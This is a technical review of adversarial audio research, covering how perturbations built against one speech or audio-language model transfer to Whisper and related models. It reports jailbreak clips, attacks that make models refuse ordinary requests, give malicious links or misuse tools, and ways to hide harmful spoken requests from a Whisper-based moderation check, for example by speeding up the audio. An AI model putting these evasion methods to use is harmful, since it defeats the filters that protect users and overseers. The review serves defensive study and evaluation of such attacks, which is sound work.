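The carrier audio should include harmless sentences and spoken harmful requests. On the harmless sentences, researchers should run both an encoder-only attack that imitates a spoken command and an end-to-end attack that targets a particular response. On the harmful requests, an end-to-end attack on the model's refusal is enough. Researchers should run each attack at several fixed levels, such as 20, 30 and 40 dB, so that they compare models under equally loud attacks.

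The noise controls matter most, as *SoundBreak* shows, and *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* provides a good model for them. Its perturbation, computed on several speech encoders including HuBERT, gave HuBERT a word error rate of 192.84%. Random noise with the same energy gave 9.83%, and the same perturbation shifted in time gave 13.92%, so loudness clearly did not explain the high error rate in that case. Sadasivan and colleagues also compared their adversarial noise with random noise of similar magnitude, but they tested both on Qwen2-Audio, the model they had attacked.

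Shifting the perturbation in time keeps its energy and spectrum but breaks its alignment with the speech. This is a poor control for a universal perturbation that imitates a command, because the shift might only make the command start later. Playing the perturbation backward would be a better control. A direct attack on Whisper at the same loudness would show how much damage is possible, and the damage from the transferred attack could then be reported as a fraction of that.

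Researchers would also need to fix the rules for sorting transcripts in advance. For example:

1. If the transcript contains the attacker's phrase, count it as targeted transfer.
2. Otherwise, if it has fewer than a tenth as many words as the speaker said, count it as suppression.
3. Otherwise, if it differs from Whisper's transcript of the unaltered recording by no more than one word in ten, count the carrier's words as preserved.
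4. Count everything else as garbled.

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers should also publish the transcripts. For harmful carriers, they should run each transcript through a text filter. They should record whether each clip worked on the source model, so that they can compare the two systems clip by clip. They should run Whisper once with the language set to English and once with automatic detection, in case a perturbation works only by changing the detected language.

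The number of clips limits what a negative result can show. If none of 17 clips produced the attacker's phrase, the true rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. With 300 clips, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

The test would take a modest amount of computing time. Dingeto and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per harmful request on a high-end graphics processor, so 300 clips would take 50 to 75 hours for each source model. Ziv and colleagues already have their altered recordings and would only need to run these and the controls through Whisper large-v3.

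## Transfer between models with the same or an inherited encoder

Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but several teams have tested adversarial audio built against one model on a closely related one. How well it transfers depends largely on the attacker's goal. Perturbations that cause transcription errors transfer very well from a public recognizer to versions fine-tuned from it. Perturbations that push a language model toward a particular answer transfer less well, even between two models from the same developer.

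### Errors that pass from Whisper to its descendants

Many organizations download a public recognizer, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues tested how much protection that secrecy gives. They fine-tuned four public recognizers, including two versions of Whisper, on about 30 hours of speech in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. They then computed perturbations on the public versions, without querying the fine-tuned ones. They ran the attack for 50 steps on each recording, with no target text, aiming only to make the correct transcript less likely.

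The fine-tuned models' word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, averaged over the four recognizers and three languages. The perturbations were at 27 dB or quieter, about the level estimated earlier for the noise Ziv and colleagues used against Qwen2-Audio. They sound like a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words.

The table gives the word error rates for the two Whisper models. The last column is for versions that Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned with a defense, TransferBreaker.

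| Model and language | Public, clean | Public, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium, Polish | 15.3% | 118.1% | 9.6% | 86.7% | 24.2% |
| Whisper medium, Portuguese | 22.2% | 147.9% | 12.5% | 83.6% | 21.7% |
| Whisper medium, Arabic | 38.4% | 164.2% | 24.7% | 110.0% | 36.5% |
| Large-v3-turbo, Polish | 13.4% | 128.0% | 9.6% | 68.4% | 20.8% |
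| Large-v3-turbo, Portuguese | 16.9% | 158.6% | 12.6% | 75.8% | 19.3% |
| Large-v3-turbo, Arabic | 37.2% | 158.4% | 24.9% | 106.1% | 38.0% |

The attack always raised the error rate more on the public model, which supplied the gradients, than on the fine-tuned version, where the increase was 45% to 75% as large. Nafez and colleagues describe the attack as nearly as effective as one with full access to the fine-tuned model. That may be right, but they report full-access attacks only on models they had trained to resist attacks, so there is no comparable figure for ordinary fine-tuned models.

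Loudness doesn't explain the damage. In a separate test, the same fine-tuned Whisper medium transcribed Polish speech mixed with ordinary babble at 15 dB. That babble has about 16 times the energy of noise at 27 dB, yet the model's error rate rose only from 9.6% to 12.9%.

Word error rate makes the transcripts look slightly worse than they are, because it counts a word with one wrong letter as an error. The character error rate, the same calculation over letters, was between 33% and 57% for the attacked fine-tuned Whisper models. A text filter would therefore have some recognizable fragments to work with, though many words would be wrong.

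The experiment doesn't show how much of this strong transfer is due to inherited weights, though they are the obvious explanation. Nafez and colleagues also fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, and those versions did about as badly on perturbations computed on the public models they came from. They don't report how wav2vec 2.0 did on perturbations computed on Whisper, which would show how much damage occurs without shared weights. The models in each pair also shared a decoder and a task. An audio-language model and Whisper have less in common, so these figures probably overestimate transfer between them.

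### How much further training weakens the link

More fine-tuning did little to reduce errors under attack. Nafez and colleagues trained Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 hours of recordings from the Polish parliament and tested them after 30 hours and then every 100 hours. Accuracy on clean speech improved steadily, but the error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points between 30 and 1,000 hours and remained at about 82%.

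This makes it more plausible that Qwen2-Audio's encoder still has many of the weaknesses it inherited from Whisper's. But Whisper was trained on the parliamentary recordings with its own decoder, for a task it could already do. Alibaba trained Qwen2-Audio's encoder to feed a language model instead of Whisper's decoder, and to handle music and other sounds as well as speech, which could change the encoder more per hour of audio.

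The direction of transfer also differs. Nafez and colleagues attacked the ancestor and tested its descendants, whereas a clip built against Qwen2-Audio and played to Whisper goes from descendant to ancestor. In the first-order account of transfer, the angle between the two models' input gradients is the same in both directions, but the receiving model's sensitivity is not, so the damage could be larger or smaller in this direction.

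### A defense against inherited perturbations

TransferBreaker changes how an organization fine-tunes a public recognizer. The model trains on clean recordings and on attacked copies of them. For about half of the attacked copies, the perturbation comes from the public model's gradients. For the rest, it comes from a mixture of the public model's gradients and those of the model in training. The mixture starts out mostly public and ends up equal. The loss for each recording is

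$$L(f_t(x),\, y) + 4\,L(f_t(x+\delta),\, y) + 2.5\,\frac{1}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

where $f_t$ is the model in training and $y$ is the correct transcript. The encoder of the model in training outputs $h_t$, which has $d$ entries, and the public model's encoder outputs $h_b$. The first two terms reward correct transcripts of the clean and attacked recordings. The third rewards the encoder for giving an attacked recording nearly the same output that the public encoder gives the clean one.

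With TransferBreaker, the average error rate under attack fell from 92.6% to 27.8%, while the rate on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. The standard alternative, training on perturbations computed only on the current version of the model, did worse on both measures, at 42.8% and 20.3%. TransferBreaker's main drawback is training time, which rose from 0.42 to 5.2 hours for each pass through the Polish data with Whisper medium.

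Cleaning the audio before transcription worked less well. A speech denoiser reduced the fine-tuned Whisper medium's error rate under attack from 86.7% to 64.2% in Polish. A more aggressive method, which removes perturbations with a diffusion model, reduced it to 51.8% but raised the error rate on clean speech from 9.6% to 23.1%.

Two results suggest that inherited perturbations do much of their damage through the encoder, though the decoder may contribute as well. In an earlier version of the defense without the third term of the loss, the recordings with more errors tended to be those whose encoder output had moved further from the clean output. Adding the term to the full defense lowered Whisper medium's error rate under attack from 28.4% to 24.2% in Polish and from 26.0% to 21.7% in Portuguese.

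The TransferBreaker defense is much weaker against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker can train the public model with the same procedure on other recordings, then compute perturbations on the resulting model. Nafez and colleagues tested this attack on three of the recognizers in Polish and Portuguese. The defended models' error rate averaged 43.1%, compared with about 24% for perturbations computed on the public models in the same six cases. Models with standard adversarial training averaged 45.0% against the informed attacker, so most of TransferBreaker's advantage disappeared.

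These tests also compare transfer between more and less closely related models. The receiving model here is the defended Whisper medium, and the figures are its word error rates.

| Model that supplied the gradients | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Public Whisper medium | 24.2% | 21.7% |
| Substitute trained on other recordings | 44.1% | 44.7% |
| Substitute trained on the same recordings, with a different random seed | 48.6% | 49.1% |
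| The defended model itself | 57.5% | 58.3% |

The first row is low partly because the defense trained the model to resist exactly those perturbations. In the other rows, attacks do more damage when the source model is more similar to the receiving one. Attacks built on the substitute trained on other recordings caused about 70% as many additional errors as a direct attack. The figure was about 80% for the substitute that had the same ancestor, training data and procedure as the receiving model and differed only in its random seed.

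A model built from a public recognizer is therefore seriously vulnerable to untargeted attacks, and ordinary fine-tuning does little to remove this weakness. Nafez and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could also choose the fine-tuned model's transcript.

### Voxtral-Mini and its larger sibling

Chen and colleagues tested whether adversarial clips still work when the encoder stays the same and the language model changes. They computed clips on the downloadable version of Voxtral-Mini and, for each kind of misbehavior, picked 50 that had worked. They sent these to Mistral's hosted versions of Voxtral-Mini and Voxtral-Small. They report that the two models have the same audio encoder, but Voxtral-Small's language model has 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion.

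| Intended misbehavior | Hosted Voxtral-Mini | Hosted Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that it can't hear the audio | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing an ordinary request | 93% | 65% |
| Stating false information | 55% | 37% |
| Giving the user a malicious link | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting another persona | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 65% | 41% |

The average success rate was 72% on Voxtral-Mini and 45% on Voxtral-Small. Even the Voxtral-Mini rate is a drop, since every clip had already worked on the local copy. Mistral's hosted models use an unknown prompt format for tools, and the output of all these models is partly random, so a clip that works once may fail the next time.

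The further drop in the second column suggests that the attack depends partly on what comes after the encoder. If the two encoders have identical weights, only the adapter and the language model can account for the drop. But if Mistral trained the encoder further, separately for each model, the weights may differ, and that difference could explain some of the drop.

Another of Chen and colleagues' results points more directly to the language model. On the local Voxtral-Mini, they optimized some clips with only one user instruction in the model's context, typed or spoken. With other instructions, these clips succeeded 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the misbehavior. Clips optimized with many instructions stayed above 77%. The model was the same throughout, and a typed instruction doesn't change the encoder's output for the clip. A perturbation can evidently fit one state of one language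 model so closely that it often fails when the user's instruction changes.

The rate for the malicious link fell the most, by nearly three quarters, while the other five rates fell by 23% to 41%. A link must be exact to work, whereas a model can refuse a request or adopt a persona in many different words. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that precise links are hard to produce on a different model. This suggests that it would be hard to make Whisper write an exact sentence using audio built to change another model's answers.

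Some of the successes on Voxtral-Small may not be targeted transfer. A model might claim that it can't hear anything, or decline to help, simply because the audio is confusing. These were two of the three misbehaviors with the highest rates on Voxtral-Small, and there is no comparison with clips that contain ordinary noise. With only 50 clips for each misbehavior, the differences between the two models for false information and personas could also be due to chance.

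The test can't show how much the shared encoder contributed to the clips' success. Both models come from Mistral, which probably trained them on similar data, so their language models may share weaknesses unrelated to audio processing. A model with an unrelated encoder, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, would have been a useful control. Chen and colleagues also attacked a hosted version of that model, but they report results only for clips computed on it. They note that transfer between model families remains weak but give no figures.

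### Jailbreaks among Whisper's relatives

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between model families. The researchers built clips against each of eight audio-language models and played them to the other seven and to two further models. Each clip was a harmful request read by a synthetic voice, with a perturbation intended to make the source model begin a compliant answer. The perturbation could be any size that kept the audio samples within their valid range. Each model received each clip ten times, and a classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. The researchers excluded requests that a model already answered without an attack.

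The table includes the source models whose encoders are shown in the family tree above. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded on four of those models and on SpeechGPT, which uses HuBERT, an encoder unrelated to Whisper.

| Computed on | Encoder | LLaMA-Omni | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-Audio | SALMONN | SpeechGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Large-v3, frozen | – | 0.0% | 3.8% | 13.3% | 1.8% |
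| Qwen2-Audio | Large-v3, trained further | 14.3% | – | 12.5% | 23.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-Audio | Large-v2, trained further | 14.3% | 0.0% | – | 36.7% | 5.0% |
| SALMONN | Whisper and BEATs | 28.6% | 0.8% | 22.5% | – | 3.6% |

A shared encoder does not seem to be decisive for transfer. The encoders of LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both come from Whisper large-v3, but no clip computed on LLaMA-Omni worked on Qwen2-Audio. Clips computed on Qwen2-Audio had a 14.3% success rate on LLaMA-Omni. Clips from Qwen-Audio, whose encoder comes from the separately trained large-v2, had the same rate, and clips from SALMONN succeeded twice as often. Direct attacks succeeded in 83.6% of attempts on Qwen2-Audio and 53.6% on LLaMA-Omni, so neither model was simply resistant to attack.

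Success depended more on the receiving model than on the source model. Clips built against each of the other models succeeded in at least 23% of attempts on BLSP, another of the eight models, but in less than 2% on Qwen2-Audio. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* suggests that Qwen2-Audio resists because Alibaba trained it on private data. It might also refuse more firmly, in which case the success rates reflect the language models' safety training as much as the perturbations.

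The percentages for SALMONN and Qwen-Audio need particular caution because they appear to be based on only three and eight requests, respectively, after the exclusions. I infer these counts from the share of requests that worked at least once in ten attempts, which is always a multiple of one third for SALMONN and one eighth for Qwen-Audio. The zero for Qwen2-Audio is much more reliable because it appears to be based on 50 requests and 500 attempts.

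One pair of closely related models did show the expected transfer. Mini-Omni and its successor Mini-Omni2, which come from the same developers, were each the best source for the other, with success rates of 22.6% and 20.3%. The next best source reached only 11.8% on Mini-Omni2. But successive versions of a model usually share more than an encoder, so this result, like the Voxtral results, fits the idea that transfer of a chosen behavior depends on how similar the whole models are.

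All the jailbreaks failed against OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, whose encoder is undisclosed. Another kind of clip, played after the user's question to make the model answer with a fixed rude sentence, worked at least once for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on the source model. However, the voice in those clips openly tells the model to say the sentence, so the spoken instruction may have been enough without the perturbation.

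### What Whisper wrote for the jailbreak clips

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* also comes fairly close to the missing experiment on Whisper. To measure how obvious its jailbreak clips would be, the study transcribed them with Whisper large-v3 and had OpenAI's moderation model rate the toxicity of the transcripts from 0 to 1. Clips with a spoken harmful request as the carrier scored above 0.7, while those with harmless speech, sound effects or music scored close to 0.

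The first result implies that Whisper's transcripts usually kept enough of the harmful request for the moderation model to recognize it. For comparison, the researchers scored clips from two other attacks. Clips from SpeechGuard, a 2024 attack that also adds computed perturbations to harmful requests, scored 0.75, and clips from VoiceJailbreak, which uses carefully worded spoken prompts with no perturbation, scored 0.78. The prompts differ, so this isn't a proper control, but it gives no sign that the perturbations hid much of the request.

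Nafez and colleagues' fainter perturbations ruined most of the transcripts they targeted. The difference probably comes from the attackers' aims. Nafez and colleagues optimized for any error in the transcript. A jailbreak with a spoken request works only if the audio-language model still understands the request, so the attacker has a reason to leave the words intact. The attacker's objective may therefore matter more to a parallel transcript check than whether the two systems share an encoder.

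The second result is evidence against targeted transfer. In these attacks, the chosen answer typically begins by agreeing to a harmful request and naming it, such as "Sure, here is a threatening letter". If Whisper had often written that answer, the transcripts would have scored well above 0. We can't tell from the scores whether Whisper transcribed the harmless carrier correctly, garbled it or wrote nothing. Because the scores are grouped by type of carrier, we also can't tell whether clips built against LLaMA-Omni, which has the frozen large-v3 encoder, behaved differently from the rest.

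Attackers can also hide a harmful carrier from Whisper by speeding up the audio. The researchers optimized the perturbation to survive this change. The toxicity score was 0.35 at double speed and 0.02 at triple speed, and the attack still succeeded every time. Whisper presumably lost the words because the speech was too fast, and the perturbation had to affect only the audio-language model.

So there is no good evidence yet that an attack on a model's answer can make Whisper write the attacker's text, and these scores suggest that it rarely does. The scores don't apply to encoder-only attacks that imitate a spoken command. Targeted transfer from those attacks to a Whisper with the same encoder weights is plausible but untested.

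### Empty transcripts

There is even less evidence on suppression. Each of Raina and colleagues' noises silenced the Whisper model it was computed on, but that result doesn't show whether the noises transfer to other models. Trying them across Whisper's main sizes would be informative, but would test transfer between similar encoders, not inherited ones.

Nafez and colleagues found that Whisper's errors were mostly insertions, so their perturbations rarely seem to have caused silence. When the perturbations damaged the encoder's output, the decoder tended to repeat itself or write fluent text unrelated to the speech. In their example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by a thank-you for watching.

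The character error rates also limit how many transcripts could have been empty, because an empty transcript has a character error rate of 100%. The fine-tuned large-v3-turbo had an overall rate of 32.8% in Polish, so blanks can have replaced at most a third of the text, and only if every other transcript was perfect. The true share must be much lower, because the other transcripts contained many errors. This doesn't mean that suppression can't transfer, since the attack wasn't designed to produce it. Maximizing errors does little to favor empty transcripts when repetition can push the word error rate above 100%.

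The Voxtral results don't settle the question either. When Voxtral-Small output a statement that it couldn't hear the audio, its language model had received the clip and generated a full sentence in reply. Whisper isn't trained to generate such replies, and there is no particular reason to expect an attack that produces one in Voxtral to make Whisper's end token more likely.

An encoder-only attack could aim for silence more directly, with a perturbation that makes the encoder's output match its output for a silent recording instead of a spoken command. A Whisper decoder behind an identical encoder would then write what it normally writes for silence, which should be nothing but is sometimes a stray word. A fine-tuned copy of the same Whisper model would be the natural first test for a noise like Raina and colleagues', since it usually keeps the original's encoder, decoder and end token.

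## Transfer between recognizers with no shared weights

The same perturbation might still fool a speech recognizer that shares no weights with the audio-language model, because both learned to turn speech into text. Almost all the evidence comes from attacks computed on one speech recognizer and played to another. As with the fine-tuned recognizers, these results probably overestimate how well an attack on an audio-language model would transfer.

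Early experiments found almost no targeted transfer, even between copies of the same recognizer. Later ones found more, but mostly with loud perturbations or between recognizers with similar training.

### A quarter of a million clips

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, trained several copies of DeepSpeech, the recognizer that Carlini and Wagner had attacked, on the same audiobook recordings. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights. They then computed perturbations on one copy to make it output one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door" or "delete my messages", and played the resulting 17,243 clips to the others. No other copy transcribed any clip as the attacker's phrase, or even ranked the phrase among its ten most probable transcripts.

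Next, they trained copies that also had the same seed, and still nothing transferred. They attribute this to small random differences that graphics processors introduce during training. These differences were evidently enough to give each copy its own weaknesses.

A second attack, which allowed changes of up to 5% in amplitude and kept only clips that fooled the source model with high confidence, gave the same result with another 239,968 clips. The clips weren't independent, because they came from 98 recordings and many shared a target phrase. But if targeted transfer were at all common, at least one of so many clips would probably have succeeded.

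Transfer did occur when the target differed only slightly from the original transcript. For each recording, Abdullah and colleagues took the source model's second most probable transcript as the target. For "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb". The other copies transcribed 6.5% of the fainter clips and 40% of the louder ones as the target. With the third most probable transcript as the target, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. An attacker who wants "open the door" has to change the transcript much more.

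These tests counted only transcripts that contained the attacker's text, so they don't show how many of the failed clips garbled the speech. That could matter just as much for a filter that reads the transcript.

### Why whole phrases rarely transfer

In 2022, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of this limited transfer. They first removed or replaced parts of DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at zero each time. They then built a much smaller recognizer, with about 250,000 weights, for only the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies identically and attacked each with no special limit on loudness.

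This time, 42% of the clips made another copy output the attacker's digit. The researchers then retrained the copies, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the digit recognizer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of a fixed summary of the spectrum | 60% |
| A convolution layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
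| One label for the whole clip instead of a letter for every frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

A longer phrase is less likely to transfer because every word in it has to transfer, which explains the last row. If each digit had an independent 42% chance of transferring, all four would transfer about 3% of the time, close to the 4% that Abdullah and colleagues measured.

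The single-label row may also help explain why refusals transferred to the larger Voxtral model more often than links did, because a refusal is closer to a single label than to an exact sequence of letters.

Whisper differs from these small recognizers in ways that could make transfer easier or harder. It has no recurrent layers, and replacing the recurrent layer more than doubled the transfer rate. But it outputs long sentences from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, which should make an exact phrase much harder to transfer.

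### A dispute over the cause

A year after the DeepSpeech tests, a different team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), disagreed with the conclusion in *SoK* (a separate paper with the same short title, and not by the team that attacked Voxtral). They argued that a perturbation's robustness may matter more than the similarity of the two models, and thought the earlier perturbations had fitted one copy of DeepSpeech too closely.

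They used the same gradient method on DeepSpeech, but optimized each perturbation to survive added random noise and confined it to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz, where most speech energy is. The carrier was a two-second clip of a song. Five of the ten everyday phrases they tried transferred to Microsoft's commercial recognizer.

| Target phrase | Clips that worked on the source model | Worked on Microsoft's recognizer | Worked on the next version of DeepSpeech | Signal-to-noise ratio |
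|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my car" | 141 | 120 | 140 | 4.9 to 12.2 dB |
| "How is the weather" | 78 | 75 | 13 | 5.1 to 6.2 dB |
| "Open the front door" | 59 | 13 | 10 | 5.3 to 8.5 dB |
| "Open the website" | 69 | 30 | 0 | 3.9 to 7.3 dB |
| "Turn off the light" | 92 | 87 | 0 | 4.9 to 9.3 dB |

Chen and colleagues counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere among Microsoft's five most probable transcripts, or DeepSpeech's ten. This criterion is generous, since a user normally sees only the top transcript. But it doesn't explain the disagreement, because the 2020 study also searched the top ten and found nothing.

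The clips for each phrase are snapshots of a single optimization, saved every ten steps, so 120 successes out of 141 are closer to one success than to 120 separate ones.

The perturbations were also loud, with 6% to 41% of the song's energy. The noise that Ziv and colleagues added to speech for Qwen2-Audio probably had at most about 0.25% of the speech's energy.

Still, the results support the claim that similarity between models doesn't by itself determine whether an attack transfers. "Turn off the light" worked almost every time on Microsoft's recognizer and never on the next version of DeepSpeech. One possible reason is that the perturbation contained something like a faint spoken phrase. The researchers found that the timing of the letters in "weather" was closer to that of a synthetic voice in two-second clips than in four-second clips. A recognizer that picks up such a phrase is making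 the same kind of mistake it would make with a quiet voice in the background, and a person might notice the voice too.

In a second test from the same paper, clips computed on Kaldi, an older open-source recognizer, fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services with the commands "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house".

The two sets of results are compatible, because standard perturbations failed completely while louder ones optimized for robustness succeeded with some short phrases. Neither study shows that a faint perturbation can make an unrelated recognizer output a chosen sentence.

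### Distortions with no target

An attacker who only wants errors can use a much simpler method. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed one for people who want to evade automated phone surveillance. It breaks speech into components, such as individual frequencies, discards the weakest and recombines the rest. The attacker raises the threshold for discarding components until the recognizer makes a mistake, which takes fewer than 15 attempts and no gradients. In one result, a recognizer transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville".

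Sixty-one people who transcribed phone calls with altered passages showed no statistically significant difference in how they perceived altered and normal speech.

Abdullah and colleagues estimated how well distorted single words would transfer among five recognizers. Words distorted enough to fool Google's phone-call recognizer had an estimated 42% chance of fooling CMU Sphinx, an older open-source system, and a 78% to 87% chance of fooling the other three. The often-quoted minimum of 42% applies only to clips made to fool that Google recognizer. Clips made to fool DeepSpeech had only a 3% chance of also fooling Google's.

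The researchers estimated transfer from distortion levels rather than transcripts. They measured the average distortion that made each recognizer fail, then counted how many clips built against another recognizer reached that level. This method assumes that only the amount of distortion matters, which is roughly what *SoundBreak* later concluded about loud perturbations.

If the assumption holds, this kind of transfer requires only that the receiving recognizer tolerate less distortion than the source model, so the two don't need to share weights. An attacker with a harmful spoken request could then look for a level of distortion that ruins the transcript but still lets the audio-language model understand the words. A transcriber that is more robust to distortion would help against this.

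In a separate test of whether a detector could spot the attack, Google's recognizer returned no text for 20% of 266 distorted recordings. The attack wasn't designed to suppress its output, so a recognizer can return an empty transcript simply because the speech is damaged.

### Noise that barely affects Whisper

Two papers from June 2026 tested newer recognizers, including Whisper, and got very different results. *Hearing the Unspoken* uses a small network to generate noise while someone is still talking. The network takes the first few seconds of speech and a language model's guess at the next words, and produces three seconds of noise at 20 dB to disrupt recognition of what the person says next. The attack is untargeted.

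The researchers trained the network on either wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, never on Whisper. They also tried a version that received the real upcoming words instead of a guess, and a universal perturbation, the same for every speaker. The table gives average word error rates over 12 timing combinations. Without an attack, the rates were about 2% for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and 4% for Whisper-small.

| Attack and source model | On the source model | On the other of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT | On Whisper-small |
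|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed words, wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Guessed words, HuBERT | 19.2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Real words, wav2vec 2.0 | 17.4% | – | 4.5% |
| Universal, wav2vec 2.0 | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |

Whisper's error rate rose by only 0.33 to 0.54 percentage points on average. These rates cover whole recordings, and most of each recording had no added noise. But even in the three seconds that were attacked, Whisper made no errors on at least half the recordings, for every combination of attack and timing. HuBERT's median error rate in the same three seconds reached 56% with noise from wav2vec 2.0.

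The paper offers three reasons besides the decoder's ability to fill in damaged words from context. Whisper's encoder can draw on the clean sound before and after the noise. Whisper also receives a spectrogram, while the other two recognizers process the raw waveform. Whisper's training on a large amount of transcribed speech may also have made its features less sensitive to short disturbances.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Some of them depend on clean context, which wouldn't help much against a perturbation that covers the whole recording. The researchers left direct attacks on Whisper to future work, so we don't know the most damage this type of noise could do to it.

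The results are good evidence that short, untargeted noise made using an unrelated recognizer has little effect on Whisper. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a perturbation that an attacker optimizes over thousands of steps for one full recording.

### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, got much more transfer, in this case with Whisper-small as the source. Instead of adding noise to the waveform, they alter a description of the speech and build a new waveform from it. The encoder of WavLM, a model trained on unlabeled speech, turns the recording $x$ into a sequence of features $E(x)$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to these features, and a vocoder $V$, a network that generates sound from features, produces the altered recording:

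$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|} \le 0.1$$

The size limit here applies to the features, and the perturbation can be at most a tenth their size. In each of 50 steps, the program uses gradients from Whisper-small to make the correct transcript less likely. It also penalizes abrupt changes in the features and unusual amounts of high-frequency sound, which would make the result seem artificial. Each recording takes about ten seconds to process.

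The attack raised Whisper-small's word error rate on audiobook readings from 4.8% to 75.4%. On the same clips, the error rate was 53.0% for Whisper-large, 42.1% for wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% for HuBERT. None of these three recognizers shares weights with Whisper-small, though Whisper-large has the same training method and much of the same design.

For comparison, the researchers ran several standard attacks, tuned to do as much damage as possible to Whisper-small without letting automatic quality scores fall too low. Two attacks that add noise to the waveform produced error rates of 77.7% and 78.8% on Whisper-small, slightly higher than the feature attack's. But on the other recognizers, the feature attack's error rates averaged 26.6 points higher than those of the strongest standard attack. Much of the damage from added noise evidently depended on details of Whisper-small.

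The paper gives no signal-to-noise ratio in its main comparisons, and one would mean little here because a vocoder changes almost every sample in a recording, even when the new version sounds the same. Liao and colleagues relied on listeners instead. Ten volunteers compared original and altered recordings and heard no difference in 86% of the pairs. When they heard only the altered versions, they noticed no significant distortion in 92%. The volunteers' transcripts of the altered speech had an error rate of 5.5%, close to Whisper-small's rate on the originals.

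The change therefore seems hard to notice, although the study had only ten listeners and doesn't report how often they heard a difference between identical recordings. Three automatic quality scores fell only slightly, one of them from 3.76 to 3.59.

Without the part that attacks Whisper, the same process produced an error rate of only 6.6%, so the vocoder does not account for the errors.

WavLM may explain some of the transfer to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. All three models learned from unlabeled speech, so a perturbation in WavLM's features may change features that the other two also use. This can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper-large was trained differently and had the highest error rate of the three receivers.

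This result is the clearest sign that separate weights don't automatically protect a recognizer from subtle, untargeted attacks. But the paper doesn't test an audio-language model, and clips that garble speech for several recognizers might also keep such a model from understanding a harmful request.

Liao and colleagues' comparison also included the muting noise from *Muting Whisper*. It gave Whisper-small an error rate of 99.5%, which is consistent with nearly all transcripts being empty. On four versions of Whisper-small trained further to resist attacks, the rate was about 6%, almost the same as without the noise. Liao and colleagues also describe the feature attack as the strongest on Whisper-large, which puts the muting noise's error rate there below 53%. The noise could therefore have erased at most about half the words.

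This is some of the first evidence on whether suppression transfers, and it suggests that suppression depends heavily on the model. However, the four versions were retrained to resist perturbations, so an ordinary fine-tuned copy might still be suppressed.

### Similar pretraining can be enough

The strongest evidence of targeted transfer without shared weights comes from recognizers that learned from unlabeled speech before they learned to transcribe, which is called self-supervised pretraining. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are both trained this way. During pretraining, HuBERT learns to predict which group of similar sounds a hidden stretch of audio belongs to.

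In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) altered 85 short audiobook recordings at about 30 dB. The target for each was the text of a different recording of similar length. They computed the perturbations jointly on large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, then tested the altered clips on 12 other recognizers.

| Receiving recognizers | Self-supervised pretraining | Match with the attacker's text | Errors against the real words |
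|---|---|---|---|
| Six, including a larger HuBERT and Data2Vec | On audiobooks, like the source models | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| A WavLM model | On audiobooks and other speech | 22% | 100% |
| Another wav2vec 2.0 model | On volunteers' recordings | 20% | 100% |
| Four others | None | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The third column is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's text, so it measures how many words match rather than how many whole sentences do. If each word had an independent 81% chance of being right, a ten-word sentence would be transcribed perfectly about 12% of the time. At 50%, this would happen about once in a thousand attempts. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true rates are probably higher. A partial match could still be enough for a filter to detect a command, or for a language model that receives the command to fill in the missing words.

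This is far more transfer than in the DeepSpeech experiments, and at a much lower volume than in the Microsoft ones. The vulnerable recognizers also had similar designs, so the researchers then tested whether pretraining was the cause. They trained two wav2vec 2.0 models on transcribed speech alone, with no pretraining, and ran a simpler attack with one source model at a time.

These scores measure matching letters instead of matching words. Two unrelated sentences match by 15% to 20% on this measure, so only higher scores suggest that the attack had some success. Perturbations from well-trained models with pretraining scored 25% to 46% on other models with pretraining, but only 4% to 8% on the two without it. Perturbations computed on one of those two scored 19% to 22% on the other, about the level of chance. All the models had the same architecture, so that can't explain the difference.

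Olivier and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack transfers only when two models rely on many of the same features, and that self-supervised pretraining encourages this overlap. The drop for the two recognizers with different pretraining data fits that idea, though each of these rows covers only one model.

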